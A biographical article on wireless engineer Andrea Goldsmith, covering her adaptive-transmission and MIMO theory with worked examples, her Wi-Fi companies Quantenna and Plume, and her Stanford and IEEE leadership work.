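# The career of Andrea Goldsmith, wireless engineer and university president

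## Berkeley, Caltech and the theory of adaptive transmission, 1986 to 1998

Andrea Goldsmith (born 1964) is an American electrical engineer and, since August 2025, the president of Stony Brook University, a public research university on Long Island, New York. Her reputation rests mainly on her mathematical work in the 1990s on how a radio transmitter should raise or lower its data rate as its link gets better or worse, which Wi-Fi and mobile phones now do routinely. She later founded two Wi-Fi companies, extended the work to links with several antennas, and won the 2020 Marconi Prize, a leading award in communications technology.

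Goldsmith earned all three of her degrees at the University of California, Berkeley. Stony Brook University's *Curriculum Vitae of Andrea J. Goldsmith* lists a bachelor's in engineering mathematics in 1986, then a master's in 1991 and a doctorate in 1994, both in electrical engineering. Her father, an engineer, wanted her to become one too. She wanted to choose for herself, so she paid her own way and took politics and literature alongside mathematics. According to Hackford (2020), in *Living Boldly*, a profile for the Computer History Museum, her first year went badly because she had a job on top of her engineering classes and felt that some people thought engineering unsuitable for women. An algebra teaching assistant, the first female graduate student she had seen in a technical field, helped make her second year better.

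From June 1986 to September 1990, between her first and second degrees, Goldsmith was a systems engineer at MAXIM Technologies, a small defence communications firm. She worked on satellite links and on packet radio, which sends data over the air in short bursts. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, *Bringing Stability to Wireless Connections*, she recalled working on hard problems with colleagues who had advanced degrees, and said she went back to university because she wanted to learn more. She returned in 1989, when the cellular industry was arguing over the technology for its second generation of phones, a debate that interested her.

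Pravin Varaiya, a Berkeley professor of electrical engineering, supervised Goldsmith's doctorate on high-speed communication over radio channels that change with time. As a doctoral student, she spent two summers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, with Gerry Foschini, whose work informed many early multi-antenna techniques. Caltech hired her as an assistant professor in September 1994, and she stayed until December 1998. Her two best-known papers of those years appeared in the autumn of 1997. One, written with Varaiya, dealt with the theoretical limit of a changing channel. The other described a practical way to get near that limit, and she wrote it with Soon-Ghee Chua, who was a Caltech undergraduate when they submitted it.

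### Radio links that fade

A signal reaches a moving phone by many paths at once, some reflected off walls, cars and the ground. The copies reinforce each other in one spot and cancel in another a few centimetres away, while large buildings weaken the signal over wider areas. Engineers call the resulting variation in strength fading. Reception depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the received signal power divided by the noise power. Engineers usually quote it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure in which 3 dB is roughly a factor of 2, 10 dB a factor of 10, and 20 dB a factor of 100.

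Fading causes far more errors than the drop in average signal strength would suggest. Okelo (1970), in *Optimization of Communication Data Rates Under Fading Conditions*, a University of London doctoral thesis, compared steady and fading links. On a steady link, the share of wrong bits falls exponentially as the SNR rises. Under Rayleigh fading, the standard model for a signal made up of many scattered reflections, it falls only in inverse proportion to the SNR. Cutting errors a thousandfold then takes roughly a thousand times the power, since nearly all the errors happen during brief deep fades. The traditional remedy was to fix the power at the level needed for the worst moments. Okelo cited experiments in which a link had needed that much power only 0.1% of the time.

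How much better could one do? Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that every noisy channel has a capacity: a highest data rate at which errors can be made as rare as one likes. For a steady channel with bandwidth B and SNR γ, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + γ)

Because of the logarithm, extra power brings diminishing returns. An SNR of 1 allows one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth, an SNR of 3 allows two, and an SNR of 15 allows four.

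In a fading channel, the γ in this formula varies, and capacity depends on whether the transmitter, the receiver or both know the channel's current state. Engineers call this knowledge channel side information. The receiver can get it by measuring the incoming signal, but the transmitter has it only if the receiver sends the measurement back.

### Water-filling in time

Goldsmith and Varaiya (1997), in *Capacity of Fading Channels with Channel Side Information*, found the capacity when both ends know the SNR at every instant. They started from an older theorem by the mathematician Jacob Wolfowitz. If a channel moves among a finite number of states and both ends always know which one it is in, its capacity is the average of the capacities of the states, weighted by the time spent in each. That theorem did not let the transmitter save power in one state and spend it in another. Goldsmith and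 Varaiya allowed this, on condition that the long-run average power stays at S. With γ now standing for the SNR that the average power would give at that moment, and p(γ) for how often each value occurs, the capacity is the largest value of

C = ∫ B log₂(1 + γ·S(γ)/S) p(γ) dγ

over all the ways S(γ) of spreading the power. The best way is

S(γ)/S = 1/γ₀ − 1/γ when γ is at or above a cutoff γ₀, and zero when γ is below it.

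The rule follows from ordinary calculus. The extra data rate from a little more power is proportional to γ/(1 + γ·S(γ)/S). At the optimum, this quantity must be the same at every moment when the transmitter is on, because otherwise shifting some power from one moment to another would raise the average rate. Setting it equal to γ₀ gives the formula. When γ is below γ₀, even a small amount of power would add less to the data rate than it would at other moments, so the transmitter sends nothing. The requirement that the average power be S determines γ₀.

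The name water-filling (Goldsmith and Varaiya wrote "water-pouring") comes from picturing the quantity 1/γ as the uneven floor of a tank, low where the channel is good and high where it is bad, with water filling the tank up to the level 1/γ₀. The depth at each point is the power to use. Engineers already knew this picture for channels that treat some frequencies better than others, where the floor runs along the frequency axis, but here it runs along time. The best transmitter raises its power when the channel is good, although the natural instinct is to raise it when the channel is bad.

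Substituting the rule back in gives a compact capacity formula, with the integral taken over all γ above the cutoff:

C = ∫ B log₂(γ/γ₀) p(γ) dγ

To prove that a real code can reach this rate, Goldsmith and Varaiya divided the range of SNRs into many narrow slices and gave each slice its own code, designed for a steady channel of that quality. The transmitter switches codes as the channel moves from slice to slice, and the receiver, which has the same SNR information, switches with it. The changing channel can then be treated as a set of steady ones, to which Shannon's theorem applies. They also proved the converse, that no scheme with the same average power can exceed this rate and keep its errors arbitrarily rare.

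For example, suppose the SNR is 1 for half of the time and 9 for the other half. If the transmitter stays on in both states, the power condition is 1/γ₀ = 1 + ½(1 + 1/9), so the cutoff is 0.643. Both SNRs are above this cutoff, which confirms that the transmitter should stay on in both states. The table compares this policy with others that Goldsmith and Varaiya studied, and with a steady channel of the same average SNR. Power is in multiples of the average.

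| Policy | Power at SNR 1 | Power at SNR 9 | Capacity (bits/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady channel, SNR 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.58 |
| Water-filling | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| Constant power, variable rate | 1 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Truncated inversion | 0 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Full inversion | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.49 |

With inversion, the transmitter raises its power when the channel fades so that the received signal stays constant, which lets it use one fixed data rate and a simple code. In the example, it uses nine tenths of its power during the half of the time when the channel is bad. Under Rayleigh fading, the capacity is zero because the average of 1/γ is infinite and no finite power can hold the received signal steady. Truncated inversion stops transmitting during the worst fades and recovers most of the loss.

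The second and third rows show that water-filling beats constant power by surprisingly little, less than 3%. Goldsmith and Varaiya found that, in all three kinds of fading they calculated, adapting both the power and the data rate to the channel gains a negligible amount of capacity over adapting the rate alone. For capacity at least, the water-filling formula that people remember from the paper matters less than adapting the rate.

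If the fading at each symbol is independent of the last, a transmitter that knows nothing about the current state of the channel and sends at one fixed rate and power can also reach 2.16 in the example, provided its code is long enough to average over good and bad moments. Adapting the rate therefore does not raise the capacity under independent fading. In her Stanford University lecture notes, *Shannon Capacity of Wireless Channels* (2017), Goldsmith states that rate adaptation alone brings no increase, but adds that this may not hold for practical schemes. Goldsmith and Varaiya justified adaptation on the grounds that most real channels have fading that is correlated from one moment to the next. On such a channel, a transmitter that does not adapt loses capacity, so 2.16 is only an upper bound for it. Its code also has to account for the correlation, and the decoder becomes more complex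 the longer the channel takes to change. An adaptive system avoids this complexity because its receiver only decodes steady channels. Goldsmith and Varaiya did not quantify the capacity lost without adaptation.

### From the limit to a working scheme

Shannon's theory sets a limit but gives no design for reaching it. Goldsmith and Chua (1997) supplied one in *Variable-Rate Variable-Power MQAM for Fading Channels*, using a standard method of sending bits called MQAM (M-ary quadrature amplitude modulation). In MQAM, each symbol is a short stretch of radio wave with one of M combinations of amplitude and phase. Plotted as dots, these combinations form a constellation. Four dots carry two bits per symbol, 16 carry four and 64 carry six. For the same power, though, more dots must sit closer together, so noise more easily makes the receiver mistake one for another.

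The scheme holds the bit-error rate (BER), the share of bits that arrive wrong, at a fixed target and lets the constellation grow and shrink. Goldsmith and Chua began with an approximate bound on the errors of MQAM:

BER ≤ 0.2 exp[−1.5 γ·(S(γ)/S)/(M − 1)]

Solving for M gives the largest constellation that the channel can bear at that moment:

M(γ) = 1 + K·γ·S(γ)/S, where K = −1.5/ln(5·BER)

Each symbol carries log₂ M bits, so the quantity to maximise is the average of log₂(1 + K·γ·S(γ)/S). This is the capacity problem with the SNR multiplied by K. The best power policy is therefore again water-filling, and the scheme performs exactly as an ideal system would with its power reduced by the factor K. This factor depends only on the error target, so it is the same for every pattern of fading.

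For a BER of one in a thousand, K is 0.283, a gap of 5.5 dB from capacity. For one in a million, K is 0.123 and the gap is 9.1 dB. Goldsmith's later Stanford University notes, *Adaptive Modulation and Adaptive MQAM* (2020), put the scheme within 5 to 6 dB of capacity, which fits only the one-in-a-thousand target. In the two-state example, that target pushes the bad state below the cutoff, so the transmitter sends nothing half of the time and doubles its power for the other half. It averages 1.30 bits/s/Hz, compared with the ideal 2.22.

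The formula for M assumes constellations of any size, including impractical ones such as 6.1. Goldsmith and Chua therefore restricted the transmitter to a few options, for instance silence, 2, 4, 16 and 64 dots. It picks the largest constellation that the channel allows, then adjusts its power to hold the error rate constant. At a BER of one in a thousand, the bound gives a required received SNR of about 10 dB for 4 dots, 17 dB for 16 and 23.5 dB for 64. With five or six options, the scheme came within 1 to 2 dB of the unrestricted one. Using a single power level for each option lost another 1 to 2 dB in simulation. This may be the paper's most useful finding for modem designers, because it means that hardware can achieve nearly all of the unrestricted scheme's performance with a handful of settings.

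The adaptive scheme saved 5 to 10 dB of power compared with a transmitter that varies its power but keeps one rate, and up to 20 dB compared with one that adapts nothing. A 20 dB saving means sending the same data with a hundredth of the power. The 5 to 10 dB saving must be over full inversion, because truncated inversion also keeps one rate and came close to the adaptive scheme in efficiency. At its best setting, however, truncated inversion left the transmitter off for between 10% and 60% of the time.

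Error-correcting codes can narrow the gap to capacity. Goldsmith and Chua expected a gain of 3 dB from a simple code and 4 dB from a somewhat larger one. They thought the gap could not be fully closed because further gains would be hard to achieve at reasonable complexity. According to the 2020 notes, coding can bridge the gap, presumably because stronger codes were developed in the intervening years.

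All of this assumes that the transmitter knows the current state of the channel, and Goldsmith and Chua acknowledged that this is demanding. For a 900 MHz signal, measuring the channel and reporting back must take less than 0.3 milliseconds in total at a walking pace of 3.6 km/h, and less than 13.3 microseconds at 90 km/h. In either case, the phone moves about a third of a millimetre in that time, a thousandth of a wavelength. They judged the first limit within reach of existing equipment and the second "more challenging". Accepting a higher error rate relaxes both limits. They advised against adapting at all if the channel changes faster than the reports can be updated.

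Errors in measuring the SNR also raise the error rate. If the receiver overestimates the SNR by 1 dB, the transmitter picks a constellation slightly too large. By the bound above, a target of one error in a thousand bits then becomes about three in a thousand, and a target of one in a million becomes about twelve in a million. Goldsmith and Chua therefore set a tolerance of 1 dB, or 0.5 dB for the stricter target. They assumed that the receiver still scales the incoming signal perfectly, and expected imperfect scaling to cause a further loss of 1 to 3 dB.

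Their last reservation concerns interference between cells. Cellular systems reuse the same frequencies in cells some distance apart, so a transmitter that raises its power when its own channel is good may interfere with users in another cell. They leave this interference out of their analysis but cite a companion study by Goldsmith and her doctoral student Mohamed-Slim Alouini, in which adapting the rate usually increased the data carried per unit of area and adapting the power usually reduced it. Together with the capacity result, this favors adapting the rate but not the power in a crowded cellular network.

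### Who had the idea first

The general idea of adaptive transmission predates Goldsmith's work. The Marconi Society, which awards the Marconi Prize, credits the benefits of the technology to "the adaptive modulation techniques that Goldsmith discovered", which is wrong if it means the general idea. Goldsmith and Chua themselves wrote that adaptive transmission "was first proposed in the late 1960's" and cited *Adaptive Feedback Communications*, in which Hayes (1968) analysed a link whose receiver reports the state of a fading channel so that the transmitter can change what it sends. Interest soon died, and they suggested that the reason may have been the hardware of the time, poor channel measurement, or radio links that had no return path.

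Work on adaptive transmission began even earlier than that. In 1970 Okelo could already review about a decade of it, including an analysis of a continuously variable data rate, automatic control of transmitter power, and JANET, a system that sent data in bursts using meteor trails. Okelo's own contribution included changing the size of the signalling alphabet as the channel faded. He used only amplitude, whereas MQAM uses amplitude and phase, but the method is recognisably the same.

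Cavers (1970), in *Adaptive rate control for time-varying communication channels with a feedback link*, calculated that a variable rate could save up to 50 dB over a fixed rate in Rayleigh fading. That figure assumes a fixed-rate link with no other protection; against the best alternative of the day, the saving was 15 to 18 dB. Cavers (1972), in *Variable-Rate Transmission for Rayleigh Fading Channels*, worked out how best to vary the rate when feedback is delayed and only a limited set of rates is available, two of the practical problems that Goldsmith and Chua took up again 25 years later. Before their paper came out, Webb and Steele (1995), in *Variable Rate QAM for Mobile Radio*, had also studied constellations that change size with the fading.

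Goldsmith and Chua made a narrower claim to novelty, which was that they optimised rate and power together to get the most data through a given bandwidth at a fixed average power and error rate. *Feedback Communications in Fading Channels* (Srinivasan and Brewster, 1974), which they did not cite, comes close to this. It described a scheme that varied both data rate and power, and reported that it beat rate control alone within the same bandwidth. So Goldsmith and Chua were not the first to vary both. But Srinivasan (1975), in the doctoral thesis from the same project, *Feedback Communication Systems for Time-Varying Channels*, measured the benefit as a reduction in errors, whereas Goldsmith and Chua maximised the data rate at a fixed error level. I think their 1997 claim stands as worded.

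I think the link to capacity is the more original achievement. Earlier researchers had calculated how much their schemes saved over some rival. Goldsmith and Varaiya proved what the upper limit was, and Goldsmith and Chua showed that an ordinary modulation method using the same policy falls short of that limit by a known amount in any kind of fading. Competitors divided the credit similarly. In *Latency and Networking Aspects of Adaptive Modems over Slow Indoors Rayleigh Fading* (1999), Torrance and Hanzo of the University of Southampton named Steele and Webb as the source of the 1990s revival and placed the Caltech group among those who followed. They credited Chua and Goldsmith with varying modulation and power jointly, with the gap to capacity that depends on the error rate, and with the finding about five or six constellations.

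Accounts of this work sometimes get the place wrong as well as the date. The Wireless History Foundation's *Andrea Goldsmith* states that she pioneered these methods "while a professor at Stanford". But she and Varaiya presented a conference paper on power control and spectral efficiency in June 1993, when she was still a doctoral student at Berkeley, and both 1997 papers give her address as Caltech. She joined Stanford in January 1999.

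## Stanford research, teaching and two Wi-Fi companies, 1999 to 2020

Goldsmith stayed at Stanford for 21 years, becoming an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2007. Her main theoretical work there was on radio links with several antennas at one or both ends, known as MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output). She told Communications of the ACM that MIMO emerged as a compelling way to raise capacity a few years after she arrived. Her group already worked on adapting single-antenna links, so MIMO was a natural area to expand into.

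### What extra antennas add

A MIMO transmitter sends a different signal from each antenna, all at the same time and on the same frequency. Each receiving antenna picks up its own mixture of them:

y = Hx + n

Here x lists the transmitted signals, y the received ones and n the noise. Each entry of the matrix H describes the path from one transmitting antenna to one receiving antenna. If reflections make the paths different enough and the receiver has the values of H, it can separate the signals much as one solves simultaneous equations. The number of data streams is limited by whichever end has fewer antennas, so four antennas at each end can carry four streams. Capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of antennas at each end, whereas extra power raises it only logarithmically.

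In *Capacity Limits of MIMO Channels* (2003), a survey of the field, Goldsmith, Jafar and colleagues warned that the early predictions of enormous gains rested on "somewhat unrealistic assumptions". If the channel changes too fast for the receiver to measure it, and the antennas fade independently, adding transmitting antennas beyond the number of symbols over which the channel stays constant does not increase capacity. But Jafar and Goldsmith found that another antenna always helps when the fading is correlated across the transmitting antennas and both ends know the pattern. Designers usually space antennas apart to avoid correlation, but for fast-moving users it may be better to put them close together.

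### One base station, several users

A base station has room for many antennas, but a phone has room for only a few. If the base station serves one phone at a time, the phone's antennas limit the number of streams, and the base station loses most of the advantage of having more antennas. It can avoid this by serving several phones at once, but then each phone receives the others' signals as interference.

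Information theorists already knew the capacity region of the uplink, from phones to base station. A capacity region is the set of all combinations of data rates that the users can have simultaneously. On the uplink, the base station receives every phone's signal, so it can decode one, subtract it and go on to the next. The downlink was harder because the phones cannot pool what they receive. With one transmitting antenna, the phones can be ranked by signal strength, and a stronger phone can decode and remove the signal meant for a weaker phone. With several antennas there is generally no such ranking, and nobody knew the capacity region.

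The base station does have an advantage because it creates the interference and can therefore calculate it in advance. Max Costa had proved in 1983 that interference known beforehand to the transmitter, but not to the receiver, does not reduce capacity. He compared this to writing on dirty paper, which gave dirty paper coding its name.

Subtracting the interference before transmission would use too much power. To deliver a 3 through interference of 48, for example, the transmitter would have to send −45. But if the receiver looks only at the last digit of the number it receives, the transmitter can send 5, because 48 + 5 = 53. Real schemes are more elaborate, but *Achieving Gaussian Vector Broadcast Channel Capacity with Scalar Lattices* (2024) proves that a method using this kind of wrap-around arithmetic on single numbers can reach any rates inside the downlink's capacity region.

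Giuseppe Caire and Shlomo Shamai were the first to suggest dirty paper coding for the multi-antenna downlink. The base station picks a signal for one phone, then picks the second phone's signal to allow for the first, and so on. Each phone gets interference only from the phones that come after it. Finding the best achievable rates means choosing the order of the phones, the power for each and the directions in which to send it. The rates are neither convex nor concave functions of these choices, so a search that improves them step by step can stop short of the best ones, and in general the only option was brute force.

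### The duality result

Vishwanath, Jindal and Goldsmith (2003), in *Duality, achievable rates, and sum-rate capacity of Gaussian MIMO broadcast channels*, found a way round this. They proved that the rates reachable on the downlink with dirty paper coding and total power P are exactly those reachable on a matching uplink, with the same channels run in reverse and the same noise, if the phones may divide the power P among themselves in any way:

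C_downlink(P) = the union of C_uplink(P₁, …, P_K) over all P₁ + … + P_K = P

The single-antenna case, which Jindal, Vishwanath and Goldsmith (2004), in *On the Duality of Gaussian Multiple-Access and Broadcast Channels*, treated in full, shows why the totals match. Take two phones with power gains g₁ and g₂, where phone 1 is the stronger, and noise of power 1. On the downlink, the base station spends P₁ on phone 1 and P₂ on phone 2. Phone 1 removes phone 2's signal, but phone 2 has to put up with phone 1's:

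R₁ = log₂(1 + g₁P₁) and R₂ = log₂(1 + g₂P₂/(1 + g₂P₁))

On the uplink, the phones transmit with powers q₁ and q₂. The base station decodes phone 1 first, while phone 2 still interferes, and then phone 2 on its own:

R₁ = log₂(1 + g₁q₁/(1 + g₂q₂)) and R₂ = log₂(1 + g₂q₂)

The two pairs of rates agree if q₂ = P₂/(1 + g₂P₁) and q₁ = P₁(1 + g₂q₂). Adding these gives q₁ + q₂ = P₁ + q₂(1 + g₂P₁) = P₁ + P₂, so the uplink needs the same total power. For instance, with gains of 10 and 1, downlink powers of 1 and 9 become uplink powers of 5.5 and 4.5, and both links deliver 3.46 and 2.46 bits/s/Hz. The division of power changes, and so does the order, since the phone with no interference on the downlink has interference on the uplink.

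With several antennas, matrices replace the powers, but a similar conversion exists. The conversion is useful because the uplink problem is concave, so any peak is the highest one and standard software finds it quickly. An engineer can solve the uplink problem and convert the answer into settings for the downlink.

For example, suppose a base station with two antennas serves two single-antenna phones with total power 10 and unit noise. In the first case, the channels are orthogonal, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each phone receives a signal from only one antenna. Serving both phones with power 5 each gives a total of 2 log₂(1 + 5) = 5.17 bits/s/Hz, while giving all the power to one phone at a time gives log₂(1 + 10) = 3.46. There is no interference for dirty paper coding to cancel.

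Now let the channels overlap, as in an example that Goldsmith and colleagues plotted, with gains of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). On the uplink, the total rate is

log₂(1 + 1.25(q₁ + q₂) + 0.5625·q₁q₂)

Since q₁ + q₂ is fixed at 10, only the product q₁q₂ can vary, and it is largest when both powers are 5. This gives 4.78 bits/s/Hz, which by duality is also the best total for the downlink. The table also includes zero-forcing, a simpler method in which the base station aims each phone's signal so that the other phone receives none of it.

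| Method | Orthogonal channels (bits/s/Hz) | Overlapping channels (bits/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| One phone at a time | 3.46 | 3.75 |
| Zero-forcing, both phones | 5.17 | 3.40 |
| Dirty paper coding, both phones | 5.17 | 4.78 |

Jindal and Goldsmith (2005), in *Dirty-paper coding versus TDMA for MIMO broadcast channels*, proved that the total rate from serving phones together is at most the best single-user rate multiplied by the number of transmitting antennas or the number of users, whichever is smaller. In the example, this limit is a factor of 2. The orthogonal channels achieve a factor of 1.49, and would achieve 1.80 with a hundred times the power.

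### Shared credit, and a later proof

Duality alone does not establish whether another scheme could beat dirty paper coding, and several groups worked on this question at about the same time. Caire and Shamai showed that no scheme achieves a higher total rate for two phones with one antenna each. They compared the rate of dirty paper coding with Sato's upper bound, which assumes that the receivers cooperate. Pramod Viswanath and David Tse used their own uplink-downlink duality to extend the result to any number of single-antenna phones. Vishwanath, Jindal and Goldsmith proved it for phones with any number of antennas, as did Wei Yu and John Cioffi, who used the theory of equalisers instead.

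These results covered only the highest total rate and left open whether dirty paper coding was also best when, say, one user needs a much higher rate than another. Weingarten, Steinberg and Shamai (2006), in *The Capacity Region of the Gaussian Multiple-Input Multiple-Output Broadcast Channel*, proved that it is, so the dirty paper rates are the full capacity region. The known proof for single antennas relied on an inequality that is tight only when certain noise and signal matrices are proportional, which often fails with several antennas. The 2006 proof replaced the channel with an "enhanced" one, at least as good for every user, in which the matrices are proportional. Rates beyond the dirty paper region cannot be achieved on the enhanced channel, and therefore cannot be achieved on the original.

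Their proof does not use duality. It also covers the case where each antenna has its own power limit, whereas Goldsmith and colleagues had noted that their duality fails when cooperating base stations each have their own power limit. Goldsmith's group therefore deserves credit for making the region computable and for helping to settle the total rate, but not for the final proof.

### What the standards use

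Wi-Fi and cellular standards use linear precoding, such as zero-forcing, instead of dirty paper coding. In linear precoding, the transmitter multiplies each user's signal by a set of weights, one per antenna, and adds the results. The Wireless History Foundation credits Goldsmith's work on duality and dirty paper coding with helping to optimise the MIMO methods in today's phones and Wi-Fi. That is fair if it means the theory gave engineers a limit to measure their designs against.

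Goldsmith helped make the case for zero-forcing, the simpler method. In *On the optimality of multiantenna broadcast scheduling using zero-forcing beamforming*, Yoo and Goldsmith (2006) looked for an alternative to dirty paper coding because it is difficult to implement. They proved that zero-forcing achieves the same total rate as dirty paper coding in the limit as the number of users goes to infinity, and gave an algorithm for choosing which users to serve together. In the table, zero-forcing does worse than serving one phone at a time if the channels overlap, but matches dirty paper coding if they are orthogonal. With many users to choose from, the base station can nearly always find a group whose channels are close to orthogonal, but a home router with three active devices has much less choice.

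### Neural networks in the receiver

Goldsmith came to machine learning late and, by her own account, "very skeptical". Her group first used it for molecular communication, in which a transmitter released acid into a liquid to send a one and base to send a zero. The chemicals linger and react with one another, and no good mathematical model of the channel existed. She told Communications of the ACM that machine learning beat the existing techniques there, so the group then tried it on ordinary radio channels.

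The best-known result is ViterbiNet, by Shlezinger, Farsad and colleagues (2019), in *ViterbiNet*, with Goldsmith as one of the four authors. It deals with channels on which echoes smear each symbol into the next few, so that every received sample y depends on the last l symbols. The classic remedy is the Viterbi algorithm of 1967. For each possible combination s of the last l symbols, it computes a cost

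c(s) = −log p(y | s)

which is low if s would probably have produced y. It then finds the sequence of symbols with the lowest total cost, and it does so efficiently by keeping only the cheapest path to each combination. No detector makes fewer errors in recovering the sequence, provided the receiver knows the probabilities p(y | s) exactly.

Only the cost calculation requires knowledge of the channel, so that is the only step ViterbiNet replaces. A small neural network learns from examples to estimate p(s | y), the probability of each combination given the received sample. Bayes' rule turns this into the quantity that the algorithm needs:

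p(y | s) = p(s | y)·p(y)·mˡ

where m is the number of possible symbols. A separate statistical model estimates p(y), and the rest of the Viterbi algorithm runs unchanged.

All the tests were simulations with two possible symbols and a memory of four, giving 16 combinations. Training used 5,000 samples and took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. One channel had Gaussian noise, and the other was a Poisson channel, which models a receiver that counts arrivals such as photons. The table gives the share of symbols that each detector got wrong. The recurrent network is an earlier design by Farsad and Goldsmith that learns the whole detection task from data.

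| Detector | Gaussian noise, SNR 8 dB | Poisson channel, SNR 28 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Viterbi with exact channel knowledge | 0.47% | 0.51% |
| ViterbiNet | 0.47% | 0.66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.85% | 0.83% |

Shlezinger and colleagues attributed the gap on the Poisson channel to their approximate model of p(y). That cannot be right, because p(y) adds the same amount to the score of every combination and so never changes which sequence has the best score. Imperfect training of the network is a more likely cause.

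ViterbiNet did better than the Viterbi algorithm when both relied on inaccurate channel estimates. It also did better under a type of noise that has frequent extreme values and no usable formula for its exact probabilities. In that test, however, the Viterbi algorithm worked from a coarse table of 50 points, so the comparison favoured ViterbiNet.

When a channel changes over time, the receiver can retrain itself. After an error-correcting code repairs a block of data, the receiver re-encodes the corrected message and uses it as new training data. This brought ViterbiNet close to the ideal detector at high SNR but helped little at low SNR, because too few blocks were clean enough to learn from. Like the original algorithm, ViterbiNet also has the weakness that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the channel's memory.

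Shlezinger, Eldar and another colleague applied the same approach to separating users in a MIMO receiver. The tutorial *Model-Based Machine Learning for Communications* (2021) uses ViterbiNet as a worked example of putting a neural network inside an established algorithm. Goldsmith made a similar point in the interview, arguing that knowing the problem well and some machine learning is worth more than knowing machine learning deeply without understanding the problem. She also warned that machine learning takes computing time and adds delay.

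### Quantenna

Goldsmith co-founded her first company, Quantenna Communications, to build Wi-Fi chips with several antennas. The name came from "Quantum leap in antennas". The team aimed for a chipset with four antennas at each end, which many people thought impossible. Sequoia Capital housed the team in an unused conference room before leading Quantenna's first major funding round, according to *Quantenna IPO*, an account by one of Sequoia's investors.

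Goldsmith was chief technology officer and a board member of Quantenna. Her CV lists these roles from September 2005 to July 2009, but other accounts give 2006 to 2008, and Sequoia Capital dates the company's founding to 2006, the year it invested. A name change may partly explain the discrepancy, since Quantenna was formerly mySource Communications, according to *Andrea J. Goldsmith*, a profile by Crown Castle, on whose board she sits.

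Quantenna sold its chips mainly to makers of home internet gateways and television boxes. A typical set paired a radio chip with a digital chip that processed the data. According to Microwaves & RF's *Quantenna Develops Wi-Fi Chips Based on Early Draft of 802.11ax*, Quantenna beat Broadcom, a much larger rival, to the first consumer chip for the Wi-Fi standard 802.11ac by nearly two months in late 2011. Goldsmith had left her post by then. The standard included an optional feature for serving several devices at once, the problem her theory addressed, and Quantenna used this feature to distinguish its products.

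Quantenna lost money as it grew. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2016), filed before it sold shares to the public, reported revenue of $83.8 million and a net loss of $7.0 million for 2015, with accumulated losses of $159.7 million. The company had shipped over 80 million chips. In October 2016 it sold 6.7 million shares at $16 each and raised $107 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *Quantenna Communications prices IPO at $16, the high end of the range* (2016). Quantenna had operating income of $2.8 million in 2018, after an operating loss of $0.9 million in 2017.

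Goldsmith returned to Quantenna in 2016 to chair its technical advisory board. In March 2019 the chipmaker ON Semiconductor agreed to buy the company for $24.50 a share in cash, 53% above its IPO price. The joint announcement, reproduced in O'Melveny's *ON Semiconductor (ON) to Acquire Quantenna Communications (QTNA) for $24.50/Share* (2019), valued the shares at about $1.07 billion, or $936 million net of Quantenna's cash. ON Semiconductor (2019) announced on June 19 that it had completed the purchase.

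### Plume

Goldsmith started her second company, Accelera, in August 2010 and was again chief technology officer and a board member, until August 2014. Accelera later became Plume. Some accounts date Plume's founding to 2014, perhaps because they do not count the years as Accelera. Plume manages home Wi-Fi, largely for internet providers. Small access points around the house together provide the Wi-Fi, while cloud software monitors the network and adjusts it, for example by changing channels to avoid interference.

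The Wireless History Foundation claims that both companies "played a major role" in moving mobile phone traffic onto Wi-Fi. Judging by the filing, Quantenna's role seems more modest. Its 80 million chips, usually sold in sets, compare with more than 12 billion Wi-Fi devices shipped worldwide by the end of 2015. But a single gateway can carry a whole household's traffic, so counting devices understates the company's reach.

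### Teaching and university government

At Stanford, Goldsmith taught EE359, a graduate course on wireless communications. Her textbook *Wireless Communications* came out in 2005, before her work on neural receivers, and has been translated into Chinese, Japanese and Russian. A second edition is due in January 2027, according to *President Andrea Goldsmith*, her official Stony Brook University biography. She also co-wrote books on MIMO, on cognitive radio (radios that sense which frequencies are free) and on machine learning for wireless systems.

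Over her career she has supervised 26 doctoral students and 22 postdoctoral researchers. Some of the students played a large part in the work she is known for. Jafar, Jindal and Vishwanath, for example, were still students when they wrote the 2003 survey with her.

She also took a growing part in running the university. The Faculty Senate, Stanford's elected body of professors, chose her as its chair for 2009–2010. Her CV, published by Stony Brook University, lists the fallout from the 2008 financial crisis among that year's topics, along with the student honour code and the possible return of military officer training after a 40-year absence. She had left Quantenna in July 2009 and did not start Accelera until August 2010. From 2010 to 2020 she sat on the group that advised the provost, Stanford's chief academic officer, on the budget, and became its longest-serving member. The trustees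 also chose her as the only professor on their finance committee.

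## IEEE leadership, honours and the Princeton deanship, 2005 to 2026

Goldsmith held volunteer posts for two decades at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in her field. The IEEE publishes journals, runs conferences and gives many of the awards that build engineers' reputations. By 2019 it had over 422,000 members, more than half of them outside the United States, and 39 technical societies. Goldsmith was most active in the Information Theory Society, which covers Shannon's field.

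Goldsmith founded the IEEE Information Theory Society's student committee in 2005 and chaired it until 2008, hoping to make the society more open to younger members and people from different backgrounds. In 2009 she was the society's first female president, and from 2018 to 2021 she was founding editor-in-chief of its *Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*. Her CV on the Stony Brook University website also lists three years on the governing board of the IEEE Communications Society. In 2019 she paid for a lecture that an early-career woman gives at one of the Information Theory Society's schools for students and postdoctoral researchers, according to that society's *Awards & Honors*.

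### Women and the IEEE's awards

In *Diversity and Inclusion in EE and the IEEE*, a set of slides from about 2019, Goldsmith recalled dozens of funding pitches for her two companies at which the "only other women in the room were serving the coffee". Her formal work on diversity at the IEEE began when she chaired the committee for its Alexander Graham Bell Medal, from 2014 to 2017. As chair, she could see figures on nominees and winners that were otherwise available only to the Awards Board and the chairs of other award committees. She told The Institute (2019), the IEEE's newspaper for members, that the figures showed that women and people from certain regions were rarely nominated for major awards.

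Her committee looked for more such nominees. In a separate discussion of why one woman had not won a medal, Goldsmith raised the issue of implicit bias, prejudice that people do not know they have. The chair then asked her to help write a guide to it for the people who judge nominations.

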